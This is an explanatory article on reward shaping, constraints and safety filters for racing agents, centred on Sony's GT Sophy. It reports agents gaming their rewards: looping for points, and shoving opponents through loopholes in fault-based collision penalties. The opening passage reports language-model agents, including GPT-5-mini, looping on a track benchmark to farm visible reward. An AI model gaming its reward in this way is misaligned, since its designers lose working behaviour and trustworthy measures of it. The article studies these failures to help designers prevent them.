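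In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the same board as text, without explaining the rules. Each run lasted 50 steps, in which a model can earn about 25 points either by going round the track or by looping. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track, earning 24 points and a hidden score of 48. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, and the two largest of these ended with about 22 points and a hidden score near zero.

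They blame a failure of exploration, because training never sampled the lap-completing policy, which they call globally optimal. That policy is optimal by the hidden score, but a lap earns no more visible reward than the loop, so sampling a few laps would not have led the training algorithm to favor them.

The hidden score is essentially course progress on a very small track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that ten agents trained on this score behaved well, whereas an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

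### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a boat this might be minus the distance to the finish. Then add to the reward for each step, from state $s$ to state $s'$, the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

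$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum collapses because each state in the middle of the run appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the run continues indefinitely and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last arrival term to nothing. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ without the bonus and $J'(\pi)$ its return with it, then for every policy

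$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Subtracting the same number from every policy's return cannot change how the policies rank. The same is true from any later state, because the bonus lowers the value of every action available there by the same amount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus based on single steps changes the best policy in at least one task, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward can't be sure that such a bonus is safe.

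Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can earn a bonus under the theorem, so the common summary that it earns none is too strong. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −100 earns −99 + 100 = 1 point on every step, for a discounted total of 100 if it stays forever. An agent that moves straight from that state to a goal with a potential of zero earns the same 100 in one step. Loitering therefore earns no more bonus than going to the goal, and the agent that loiters never collects the reward for the task.

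In the hypothetical lagoon, a bonus based on distance to the finish would give the boat points as it circled toward the finish and take them back as it circled away. The 1,000 points for finishing would then make finishing the better choice, provided that the agent's horizon was long enough to include them.

In CoastRunners, the score was the agent's only reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the game's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. But a potential-based bonus with no task reward gives every policy the same return, so OpenAI would have had to add a reward for finishing as well as make the bonus potential-based.

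### Limits of the theorem

The last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, remains in the total when a run ends. If the potential is the distance covered so far and a crash ends the run, a car that crashes halfway round keeps credit for half the course, so the total depends on where it crashed. The usual remedy, also given in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends a run. The crash then removes all the credit. Bahrpeyma warns that a potential learned during training may not meet this condition, so the designer has to impose it.

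A potential may change during training, but the bonus for each step must then use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Many training programs store past steps and reuse them. According to Bahrpeyma, if a program updates only the new state's potential in a stored step, the potentials no longer cancel.

In a race, several agents may be learning at once, and the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The guarantee for potential-based bonuses is weaker here than for a single agent. The bonuses leave the equilibria unchanged, where an equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

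The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. A designer who already knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In a grid where moves succeeded about 80% of the time, they divided the number of cells to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential.

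Results with neural networks don't always match the theory. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, though in the idealised theory it should make no difference. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot. The potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted them. For an engineer who sets weights by hand, this lower sensitivity may be more useful than faster learning.

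### Why course progress is different

On a closed circuit, course progress is not a potential-based bonus, although it resembles one because it is a change in the car's position. A potential has a single value for each state, and a car that crosses the start line at the same speed on every lap is in the same state each time. A potential that rose by one point for every metre of track would therefore have to fall by the full length of the track somewhere on each lap. If the drop came at the start line of a 5,700-metre circuit, the car would lose 5,700 points there.

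Designers leave out that drop, so each lap adds the length of the track to the undiscounted return. This is the one loop they want the reward to encourage, because the task in circuit racing is to drive laps.

A designer could make the total distance driven, $c_t$, part of the state by counting laps. The potential-based bonus would then be $\gamma c_t - c_{t-1}$, which gives a parked car and a fast one the same return over an endless run. The progress reward has no $\gamma$, and the difference is

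$$(c_t - c_{t-1}) - (\gamma c_t - c_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\,c_t$$

This part of the reward gives the car more on every step the farther along the course it is. For a car that gains $d$ metres per step, its discounted total is $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is the entire return from course progress. All the incentive to drive fast therefore comes from this part, which the theorem does not cover.

The rewards from small loops on the track cancel or nearly cancel. A car that drives ten metres forward and ten metres back gains ten points and then loses ten, and discounting leaves it slightly ahead because the gain comes first. Under this reward, the gridworld boat would earn almost nothing by moving back and forth.

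However, an exception to a reward can reopen a loop. Wurman and colleagues switched off GT Sophy's progress reward while the car was off course, to reduce the incentive to cut corners. If this were the only reward, a car could drive forward on the track, return along the grass without losing points, and earn the reward for the same stretch again. A separate penalty for leaving the course discourages this, and continuing forward earns far more.

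### GT Sophy's passing bonus

To stop GT Sophy from settling in behind fast opponents, Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars. Let $g_i$ be the distance along the centreline from the agent to opponent $i$ before a step, positive if the opponent is ahead, and $g_i'$ the distance after it. The bonus, before weighting, is

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (g_i - g_i')\,\max\big(\mathbf{1}(g_i),\,\mathbf{1}(g_i')\big)$$

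where $\mathbf{1}(g)$ is 1 if the opponent is no more than 20 metres behind the agent or 40 metres ahead of it, and 0 otherwise. Moving from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres in front earns 60 points. If the opponent then reverses the move, the agent loses 60.

Without that penalty, the agent could have let a car past and overtaken it again for another 60 points, much as the bicycle earned rewards by circling. Wurman and colleagues say they made the bonus and penalty symmetric to leave "no positive-cycle reward loops to exploit" and to encourage the agent to defend its position. Removing the bonus lowered the agents' average team score in four-against-four races, apparently from 19.7 to 14.9 of the 39 points available. The bonus also makes risky passes more attractive, and the agent was penalized separately for collisions.

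Inside the 60-metre window, gains and losses of ground cancel exactly. Changes in the gap outside the window do not count, so the formula needs a rule for steps that cross an edge. If it counted only steps that ended inside the window, an agent could drop from 39 to 41 metres behind an opponent without losing points, earn 2 points by closing to 39 again, and repeat this indefinitely. The max operator prevents this by counting any step that starts or ends inside the window, so the agent also loses 2 points when it drops back.

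The agent can still gain a little reward by dropping back slowly and returning quickly. At ten steps a second, a car losing ground at 1 metre per second leaves the window in a step of 0.1 metres. If it returns at 20 metres per second, the step that takes it back inside covers 2 metres, all of which count. The full cycle can therefore earn almost 2 points. This hardly matters, because a car at racing speed earns more than that from course progress in a tenth of a second. Designers could close the loophole by treating every gap above 40 metres as exactly 40.

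Lapping creates a much larger loop. If the training program measures the gap by position on the circuit, an agent that laps a slow opponent can earn another 60 points for passing it again. Designers don't need to prevent this, for the same reason they let course progress accumulate from lap to lap.

Wurman and colleagues made an exception at the Sarthe circuit, where they switched off the passing bonus in the first and final chicanes to discourage the agent from cutting corners to gain a place. This breaks the symmetry that ruled out profitable cycles, because an agent could lose ground in a chicane without a penalty and then earn points for regaining it on the next straight. The agent would have to give up some course progress to do this, and Wurman and colleagues report no such behaviour.

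Discounting also favours early passes over lasting ones. If a pass earns 60 points all at once and the other reward terms are ignored, then with GT Sophy's discount factor, passing now and losing the place five seconds later is worth 24 points (60 for the pass minus a discounted 36 for the lost place). Waiting ten seconds for a pass that lasts is worth 21. The bonus would therefore encourage GT Sophy's habit of passing at the first chance, though Wurman and colleagues do not attribute the habit to it.

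## Expressing limits as penalties, constraints or safety filters

GT Sophy could earn its rewards for progress and passing more easily by driving on the grass to cut a corner or go round an opponent. Designers can discourage this by subtracting reward whenever the car leaves the road. They can also limit how much the car leaves the road on average, or have a planner or filter reject any action that would take it off the road.

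### GT Sophy's penalties

Wurman and colleagues chose to subtract points. If $o$ is the total time the car has spent off course, $v$ is its speed in kilometres per hour, and a prime marks the value after a step, the off-course penalty before weighting is

$$R_{\text{off}} = -(o' - o)\,v'^2$$

The wall penalty has the same form, with time in contact with a wall in place of time off course. A third penalty covers sliding tyres:

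$$R_{\text{slip}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \min(|\rho_i|, 1)\,|\theta_i|$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the slip ratio of tyre $i$, which measures the mismatch between the wheel's rotation and the car's speed, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the direction the tyre points and the direction it slides. No racing rule forbids sliding, but Wurman and colleagues added this term to help the agent learn, because a sliding car is harder to control. They left it out at the Sarthe circuit. The term would be wrong for a drifting agent, which has to slide.

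Squaring the speed in the off-course penalty made training less stable, because leaving the course at high speed produced a very large penalty. Wurman and colleagues limited the size of the resulting updates to the network that estimates future reward. At Sarthe, where the car can exceed 300 km/h, they multiplied time off course by speed instead of speed squared, and doubled the penalty in the first and final chicanes.

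### When a short cut pays

Suppose a car spends $\tau$ seconds on the grass and saves $\Delta t$ seconds by doing so. It travels at $v$ km/h both on the grass and afterwards, and earns one point per metre of progress. The time saved is then worth the distance the car covers in it, which is $v\,\Delta t/3.6$ metres. If the squared penalty has a weight of $w$, it costs $w\,\tau v^2$ points. Ignoring discounting, the short cut pays if

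$$\frac{\Delta t}{\tau} > 3.6\,w\,v$$

With an invented weight of 0.001, consider a cut that saves half a second but puts the car on the grass for one second. At 100 km/h, the saved time is worth 13.9 points and the penalty is 10, so the cut raises the total reward. At 200 km/h, it lowers the total reward, because doubling the speed doubles the value of the saved time to 27.8 points but quadruples the penalty to 40.

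In the Sarthe version, $v$ drops out of the condition. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty is proportional to the distance driven off course, regardless of speed. A cut that increases total reward at 100 km/h would also do so at 200 km/h if it saved the same time per second off course.

This calculation gives the car credit for the stretch of centreline it bypassed. GT Sophy gets no such credit, because its progress reward is switched off while it is off course. If the car would have averaged $u$ km/h on the road, it forgoes $u(\tau+\Delta t)/3.6$ points. Even without a penalty, the cut then pays only if

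$$v\,\Delta t > u\,(\tau + \Delta t)$$

In the example, the car would have to go more than three times as fast after the cut as it would have gone through the corner. That could happen at a 60 km/h hairpin before a long straight. Wurman and colleagues added the speed-squared penalty to further deter cuts that gain a lot of ground.

At Lago Maggiore, removing the off-course penalty slowed the average lap across five training runs from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The share of laps within the track limits also fell, from 98% to 90%.

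Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) reports that at Sarthe, by contrast, an agent trained without the penalty lapped faster by ignoring the track limits, although the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties. Wurman and colleagues do not explain the slowdown at Lago Maggiore. Perhaps running wide there was usually a mistake, and the penalty helped the agent learn to avoid it. They describe the corners at Sarthe as particularly easy to cut, so leaving the road there was more often an advantage.

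Doubling the penalty did not stop GT Sophy from exceeding the track limits. In the October 2021 race at Sarthe, the game gave both GT Sophy and the human drivers several small penalties for doing so, particularly in the final chicanes.

*Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter limit for a simulated motorbike, which loses points as soon as either tyre leaves the track. It compared an agent trained on gradually harder riding lines with one trained on the ideal line throughout. After the same amount of training, the agent with the gradual training averaged 90.75 seconds a lap at Barcelona and spent 1.17 seconds off the track, compared with 91.32 seconds a lap and 2.15 seconds off the track for the other. Both agents had the same penalty, so the cleaner riding came from the better training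 method.

A penalty can also help an agent that learns by copying an expert. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025), the expert drove close to the limits, and a small copying error in a fast, tight turn was enough to take the learner across the track boundary. When the researchers added a penalty for breaking the constraints, the average lap time stayed about the same, but lap times varied less.

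### Limits on the average

A designer who sets a penalty weight can't easily predict how much time off course it will produce. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer set that amount directly. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the training problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's expected return, $J_C$ is its expected cost and $d$ is the limit. A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

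$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary training with a penalty of $\lambda$ points per unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy, measures the average cost $\hat{J}_C$, and then changes the weight by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.2 seconds off course per lap and $\eta$ is 5. With no penalty, the agent averages 1 second off course, so the algorithm raises $\lambda$ to 4 points per second. The agent now averages 0.6 seconds, and $\lambda$ rises to 6. If the average then drops to 0.1 seconds, $\lambda$ falls to 5.5. An agent that gains time by running wide will therefore tend to use the full 0.2 seconds.

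A limit on the average still allows individual laps to exceed it. If a crash counts as 1, everything else counts as 0 and the limit is an average of 0.1 per lap, then nine clean laps and one crash satisfy the constraint exactly. Similarly, a limit of half a second off course per lap, on average, allows ten laps that each run wide for half a second, or nine clean laps and one with five seconds in the gravel. A team with only one car might prefer to limit the average over the worst tenth of laps, which is half a second in the first case and five seconds in the second.

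*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* applied the Lagrangian method to a car's stability, with limits on yaw rate and sideslip. Yaw rate is the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis. Its maximum is $\mu g/v$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $v$ is speed in metres per second. At 40 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 1, the maximum is about 14 degrees a second. Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

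The researchers trained their agent on a simulated Berlin street circuit and tested it there and at Modena, where it had not trained. They compared it with model predictive control and with a simpler Lagrangian agent with no racing line to guide it. The table gives average lap times, then yaw-rate and sideslip violations adjusted for lap time.

| Controller | Berlin | Modena |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 64.2 s; 9.0 and 1.9 | 56.4 s; 10.5 and 1.7 |
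| Simpler Lagrangian agent | 104.6 s; 7.7 and 0.9 | 50.1 s; 16.5 and 4.1 |
| Lagrangian agent with racing line | 53.9 s; 17.4 and 5.1 | 45.5 s; 17.1 and 5.7 |

The fastest agent on both tracks broke both limits far more often than model predictive control did. The simpler Lagrangian agent had the fewest violations at Berlin, where it was very slow. At Modena, its average speed was nearly 80% higher than at Berlin, but its yaw-rate violations more than doubled. The training algorithm had adjusted $\lambda$ to the agent's driving at Berlin, and nothing enforced the limits after training.

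Nor was the cost in training a count of violations. If $h$ is the margin left before the limit and $\dot{h}$ is its rate of change, the yaw-rate cost is

$$c = \max\big(-(\dot{h} + \alpha h),\, 0\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A car well inside the limit incurs a cost if it approaches the limit too quickly. A car beyond the limit incurs none if it is returning fast enough, although the test results count it as a violation. An agent could therefore satisfy the training constraint and still do badly in the table.

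### Limits inside the planner

In model predictive control, a limit can be a hard constraint, which every plan must satisfy even if breaking it would save time. The drift planner in *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* sets such constraints on the car's speed, slide angle, steering and position on the road.

The position constraint has to account for the car's angle, because a car travelling partly sideways takes up more of the road. If $l$ is the sideways position of its centre of mass, $a$ the distance from there to the front axle, $W$ the car's width and $\Delta\psi$ its angle to the road, then the front left corner is at

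$$l_L = l + a\sin\Delta\psi + \tfrac{W}{2}\cos\Delta\psi$$

If $a$ is 1.4 metres, as in the planner, and the car is 1.8 metres wide, that corner is 0.9 metres left of the centre when the car points straight ahead and 1.48 metres left when it points 30 degrees to the left. A planner that ignored the angle would put the corner more than half a metre over the edge.

As printed, the planner's formulas cover only the front left and rear right corners, which stick out furthest when the car points left. When it points right, the other two corners stick out furthest, and a plan could put them off the road without breaking the constraint. The planner also treats the car as only as long as the distance between its axles, so the front and rear overhangs can cross the edge too.

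Tyre grip sets another limit. A tyre can produce only so much force in total, and braking and cornering share it:

$$F_x^2 + F_y^2 \le (\mu F_z)^2$$

Here $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the forces along and across the tyre, and $F_z$ is the load on it. A tyre that uses 80% of its grip for braking has 60% left for cornering.

A grip constraint is only as accurate as the grip estimate behind it. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* limits sideways acceleration to 12 m/s² when it computes the speed profile for its racing line, which allows 24.5 m/s in a corner of 50-metre radius. If a damp surface allowed only 10 m/s², the car could take that corner at no more than 22.4 m/s, so it would run wide at the planned speed even though the plan satisfied every constraint.

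A hard limit can also leave the solver without an answer. Suppose a bump pushes the car ten centimetres over the edge of the track. Every plan starts from the car's current position, so every plan breaks the constraint at once, just when the car most needs a way back. Engineers therefore often add a slack variable $\xi_k$, which lets the limit stretch at a price. If $e_k$ is the car's distance from the centreline at step $k$ of the plan, the constraint becomes

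$$|e_k| \le e_{\max} + \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

and the cost function includes a charge for $\xi_k$. The form of the charge matters. Suppose each metre beyond the edge gains the car $g$ points. With a charge of $\rho\,\xi^2$, the solver's best choice is $\xi = g/(2\rho)$, so it always goes at least slightly over the edge. If $g$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 100, it goes over by one centimetre. With a charge of $\rho\,\xi$ and $\rho$ greater than $g$, the solver stays inside whenever it can. Either way, slack turns the constraint back into a penalty, and its weight again determines how the car drives.

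### Filters that override the driver

A safety filter sits between the driving policy and the car and changes only the actions that fail a safety test. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive while the car is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter finds the action $u$ closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{task}}$ that stops $h$ from falling too fast:

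$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

If $h$ is the distance to a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the car may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away. As long as the car can meet this condition, it never reaches the wall. A car at the limit of its grip may have no action that meets it, so the barrier function must also account for braking and cornering ability.

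A safety filter can greatly reduce how often a poorly trained policy leads to collisions. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested one on a deliberately undertrained policy in four road-driving scenarios. The car hit the road boundary an average of 7 to 29 times per 30-second run without the filter, depending on the scenario, and did not hit it in any of the 20 runs with the filter.

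Racing is harder for safety filters because the tyres slide. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a simulated car drove among obstacles on a track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. A conventional barrier filter was unsafe in 29% to 35% of runs. Its safety proof assumed that the tyres never slide, but the simulated car's tyres did. A standard planner with no filter crashed once in 200 runs at 3.5 metres per second. Adding a filter learned from data matched that result, which left little room for improvement. The learned filter also uses slack, which lets the car break the limit by some amount, so safety is guaranteed only to within that amount.

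Some filters offer weaker guarantees. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses a filter that corrects the car's steering according to the nearest wall its laser scanner detects. The paper claims only a local and instantaneous guarantee. A filter that adjusts only steering could let a car enter a corner too fast, with each command passing the check until no steering angle is safe.

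A filter can also keep the car safe but make it lose the race. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on the same driving policy, running 1,000 simulated one-tenth-scale races with each. The car had two laps to overtake as many slower cars as it could, and a pass counted only if the car stayed ahead for five seconds.

| What the filter protects | Races without a collision | Passes per race | Time for two laps |
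|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111.4 s |
| Getting ahead safely | 56.8% | 3.6 | 116.4 s |
| Getting ahead and staying ahead safely | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97.4 s |

The filter that only avoided collisions often left the car stuck behind a slower opponent. The second filter did not account for what happened after the car got ahead, so the car could collide just after a pass or lose the place again. The third kept the car in positions from which it could still pass and then stay ahead safely, and it was faster with almost no loss of safety. Oh and colleagues prove that the third filter works if its estimates of future safety are exact. Their neural networks give only approximate estimates, and 2% of the races with this filter still included a collision.

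An agent trained with a safety filter may come to rely on it. Penalizing the agent for triggering the filter, as Hildisch and colleagues did, discourages this.

### Limits that miss their purpose

An agent can respect every limit and still drive in a way its designers dislike, because a limit is also a proxy for what they want. GT Sophy's off-course penalty used the game's signal, which counted a car as off course only when at least three tyres were out of bounds. Wurman and colleagues used this signal because the edges on their track map did not match the game's rules, which often allow cars to use kerbs and tarmac beyond the edge. GT Sophy could therefore drive with two tyres on the grass without incurring an off-course penalty, and still keep its progress reward.

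In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, Wurman recalled that GT Sophy sometimes used this freedom to put two tyres on the grass, which was legal in the game but not quite what a driver could do in a real race car. When Sony AI prepared the agent for release in Gran Turismo 7, the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, wanted it to model good racing style. Wurman's team changed it to stay between the lines more, and he described the result as still very fast but a little cleaner. The original limit suited an agent that had to beat champions under the game's rules, but it was misspecified for one that was supposed to set an example.

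Changing a limit does not always require retraining the agent. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) adds a planner on top of the finished GT Sophy policy to keep the car on course, and measures the result by lap time and the number of steps off course. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the approach can take as few as 100 laps of data, while a comparable reinforcement learning method needs 80,000.

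A penalty's formula, taken literally, can reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Ghisi and colleagues multiply their motorbike's progress reward by −1 when the bike points the wrong way round the track. But a bike riding the wrong way already makes negative progress, so multiplying by −1 makes the reward positive. The trained agents still completed normal laps, perhaps because the program measures distance without a sign or because the separate penalty for moving backwards outweighs the error.

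The crash penalty in *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* gets smaller the longer the car has survived. The paper describes the penalty as inversely proportional to the square of that time, but its formula and coefficients give an exponential decline:

$$R_{\text{crash}} = -100{,}000\,e^{-0.05t}$$

The penalty for a crash is 100,000 points at the start, about 37,000 after 20 seconds and about 10,500 after 45 seconds. Between 10 and 40 seconds it falls by a factor of 4.5, whereas an inverse-square penalty would fall by a factor of 16.

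The researchers wanted to discourage early failures. A shrinking penalty helps early in training, because a crash after 20 seconds scores better than a crash after five. Once the agent can finish a lap, however, the same formula penalizes a crash least in the last corners, so the agent has less reason to avoid risks there.

Suppose the planned optimum is 46 seconds and the car, 45 seconds into its lap, is on course to finish in 50. It would then earn a finishing reward of about 44,900 points. A riskier line would get it home in 48 seconds, for about 67,000. If $p$ is the chance of crashing on that line, the gamble pays when

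$$67{,}000\,(1-p) - 10{,}500\,p > 44{,}900$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 28%. If the crash penalty had stayed at 100,000 points, the agent should have refused any risk above 13%. This leaves out discounting and the smaller rewards at each step, but the shrinking penalty roughly doubles the risk worth taking to save two seconds. A real car would suffer just as much damage in a late crash as in an early one.

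### When crashing ends the losses

A crash can also be attractive because it ends the episode. Suppose an agent loses one point at every step, is 200 steps from the finish, and loses 50 points if it crashes. Without discounting, it would lose 200 points by driving to the finish and 50 by crashing straight away, so a perfect optimiser would crash. With GT Sophy's discount factor, it would still lose about 84 points over the 200 steps. The crash penalty has to exceed the total loss that the agent avoids by crashing, so a penalty many times the loss from a single step may still be far too small.

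Ghisi and colleagues trained agents to ride a motorbike using a reward with a dozen terms, most of them penalties, but none for falling off. A fall ends the episode, as does staying too long in certain penalised states, such as standing still. A competent rider loses by falling because it gives up future progress rewards. However, a beginner that loses more in penalties than it earns from progress could gain by falling early, provided the algorithm counts nothing after the reset. Halfway through training, one agent was still falling and could not complete a lap. They report that it repeatedly lost control in the same part of the track, so a lack of skill explains the falls at least as well as the incentive does.

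Designers can remove the incentive to crash by penalizing a crashed agent for the steps it had left to drive. GT Sophy's training instead makes the car recover and carry on after a crash, losing progress in the meantime. The sample code that Wurman and colleagues published never marks a step as final. When an episode reaches its time limit, the algorithm still counts an estimate of the rewards the car would have gone on to earn. GT Sophy therefore cannot escape future penalties by crashing.

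## Racing etiquette and other rules that resist exact definition

A penalty for leaving the track works because Gran Turismo reports when a car is off course. Contact between cars is harder to penalise fairly. The game sets a flag when two cars touch, but the flag doesn't show who was to blame or whether the contact was serious. In top-level races, human officials called stewards decide both. If they punish a driver, the game slows that driver's car to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track until the penalty runs out.

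### What stewards judge

Wurman and colleagues note that cars often touch by accident and that stewards accept a little of this. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards also consider context, such as how the contact affects each car over the next few seconds. They might ignore a bump on a straight but punish the same bump in a corner if it sends the other car off the road.

Blame can also depend on another driver's mistake. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. If the agent is close behind and has not allowed for this, it hits the human's car and gets the penalty. In chess or Go, a player's poor move never leads to a penalty for the opponent.

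Sony AI needed a formula that could score contact automatically, because stewards could not have judged every contact during training. To train one policy for racing in traffic, the team ran 21 PlayStations, each with up to 20 cars, for 7 to 12 days. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's 2026 retrospective that the team also had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

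### From timid to ruthless

The simplest formula penalised the agent for every collision. MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic (2022) report in *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* that agents trained this way were sometimes too cautious against expert players at Polyphony Digital. They braked near other cars or gave way when one approached, which an opponent could have learned to exploit. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove round the track alone.

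The agent lost points even when another driver hit it, so it could protect itself by staying away from other cars but not by careful driving alone.

Wurman and colleagues then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to identify the car at fault, but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and what stewards had told them. They tried several versions, but the agent always found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. As the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive.

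A rule can assign blame correctly in 95 of 100 ordinary collisions and still fail as a training signal, because the agent is not limited to ordinary collisions. If the rule always excuses a certain kind of sideways nudge, the agent can learn to use that nudge every time.

GT Sophy's first event against top human drivers was in July 2021. Just over a week before it, the team raced its latest agents against some of Polyphony Digital's best players. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The players warned that officials would throw such agents out of the real event. MacAlpine and colleagues attribute this behaviour to loopholes in the fault-based penalties.

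### A small penalty for everything

In the week that remained, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. The new reward had a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for the worst kinds. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent has collided with opponent $i$ and 0 otherwise. Before weighting, the penalty for any collision is

$$R_{\text{any}} = -\max_i c_i$$

The maximum means that hitting two cars at once costs no more than hitting one. The rear-end penalty also depends on speed:

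$$R_{\text{rear}} = -\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}(\ell_i > \ell)\,\lVert \mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ and $\ell_i$ are the distances of the agent and the opponent along the centreline, and $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are their velocities. The term $\mathbf{1}(\ell_i > \ell)$ is 1 if the opponent is ahead and 0 otherwise. The penalty for running into a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second is 25 times the penalty at 2 metres per second.

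The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at Sarthe, where simply raising the any-collision penalty had made the agent very timid:

$$R_{\text{unsporting}} = -\max_i u_i$$

On a straight, $u_i$ is 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes opponent $i$. In a curve, it is 1 for any collision with that opponent, unless the opponent rear-ended the agent.

A simplified calculation suggests why a small penalty for every contact can close loopholes without making the agent timid. Suppose gaining a place is worth $B$ points and each collision costs $C$. An agent that shoves its rival aside collides every time, so shoving pays only if $B > C$. An agent that tries to pass cleanly collides with some probability $p$, so trying pays if $B > pC$. Designers want the agent to try clean passes but not to shove, which requires

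$$B < C < \frac{B}{p}$$

Suppose a place is worth 30 points, the agent collides in one of every ten attempts to pass cleanly, and it gets the place whether or not it collides. The collision penalty has to be more than 30 points to deter deliberate shoves, but less than 300 so that trying to pass cleanly is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 50, a shove loses 20 points, while trying to pass cleanly gains 25 on average.

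Some shoves are worth far more than 30 points because they put a rival out of contention. The larger penalties can deter these shoves without raising the penalty for every accidental touch.

The larger penalties still miss some fouls. If the agent brakes sharply on a straight and the opponent behind runs into it, the rear-end penalty is zero because the agent is ahead, and the unsporting-collision penalty is zero because the agent has neither rear-ended nor sideswiped anyone. Only the any-collision penalty applies. Wurman and colleagues report no such behaviour.

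### The two events of 2021

At each event, four copies of GT Sophy raced four top human players on three tracks. Teams earned points for finishing positions, with double points at Sarthe. The table lists GT Sophy's score first. The July scores for individual races are calculated from the team totals and finishing positions in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022).

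| Event | First two races | Sarthe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 40–38 | 30–48 | 70–86 |
| October 2021 | 54–24 | 50–28 | 104–52 |

In July, GT Sophy's cars incurred two collision infractions and one warning, while the humans incurred one infraction. In October, most of the incidents were at Sarthe, where GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact and the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

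*Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2022) says penalties were a key reason for GT Sophy's loss in July and that learning to avoid them was decisive in October. The penalty counts don't support this, because GT Sophy had at least as many contact penalties in October as in July.

Sony AI's review of the July race at Sarthe found other faults. One car spun after switching mid-corner between its policy for driving alone and its policy for traffic. GT Sophy also drove more slowly than it needed to when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead. On the last lap, one of its cars passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, then braked and let him back through.

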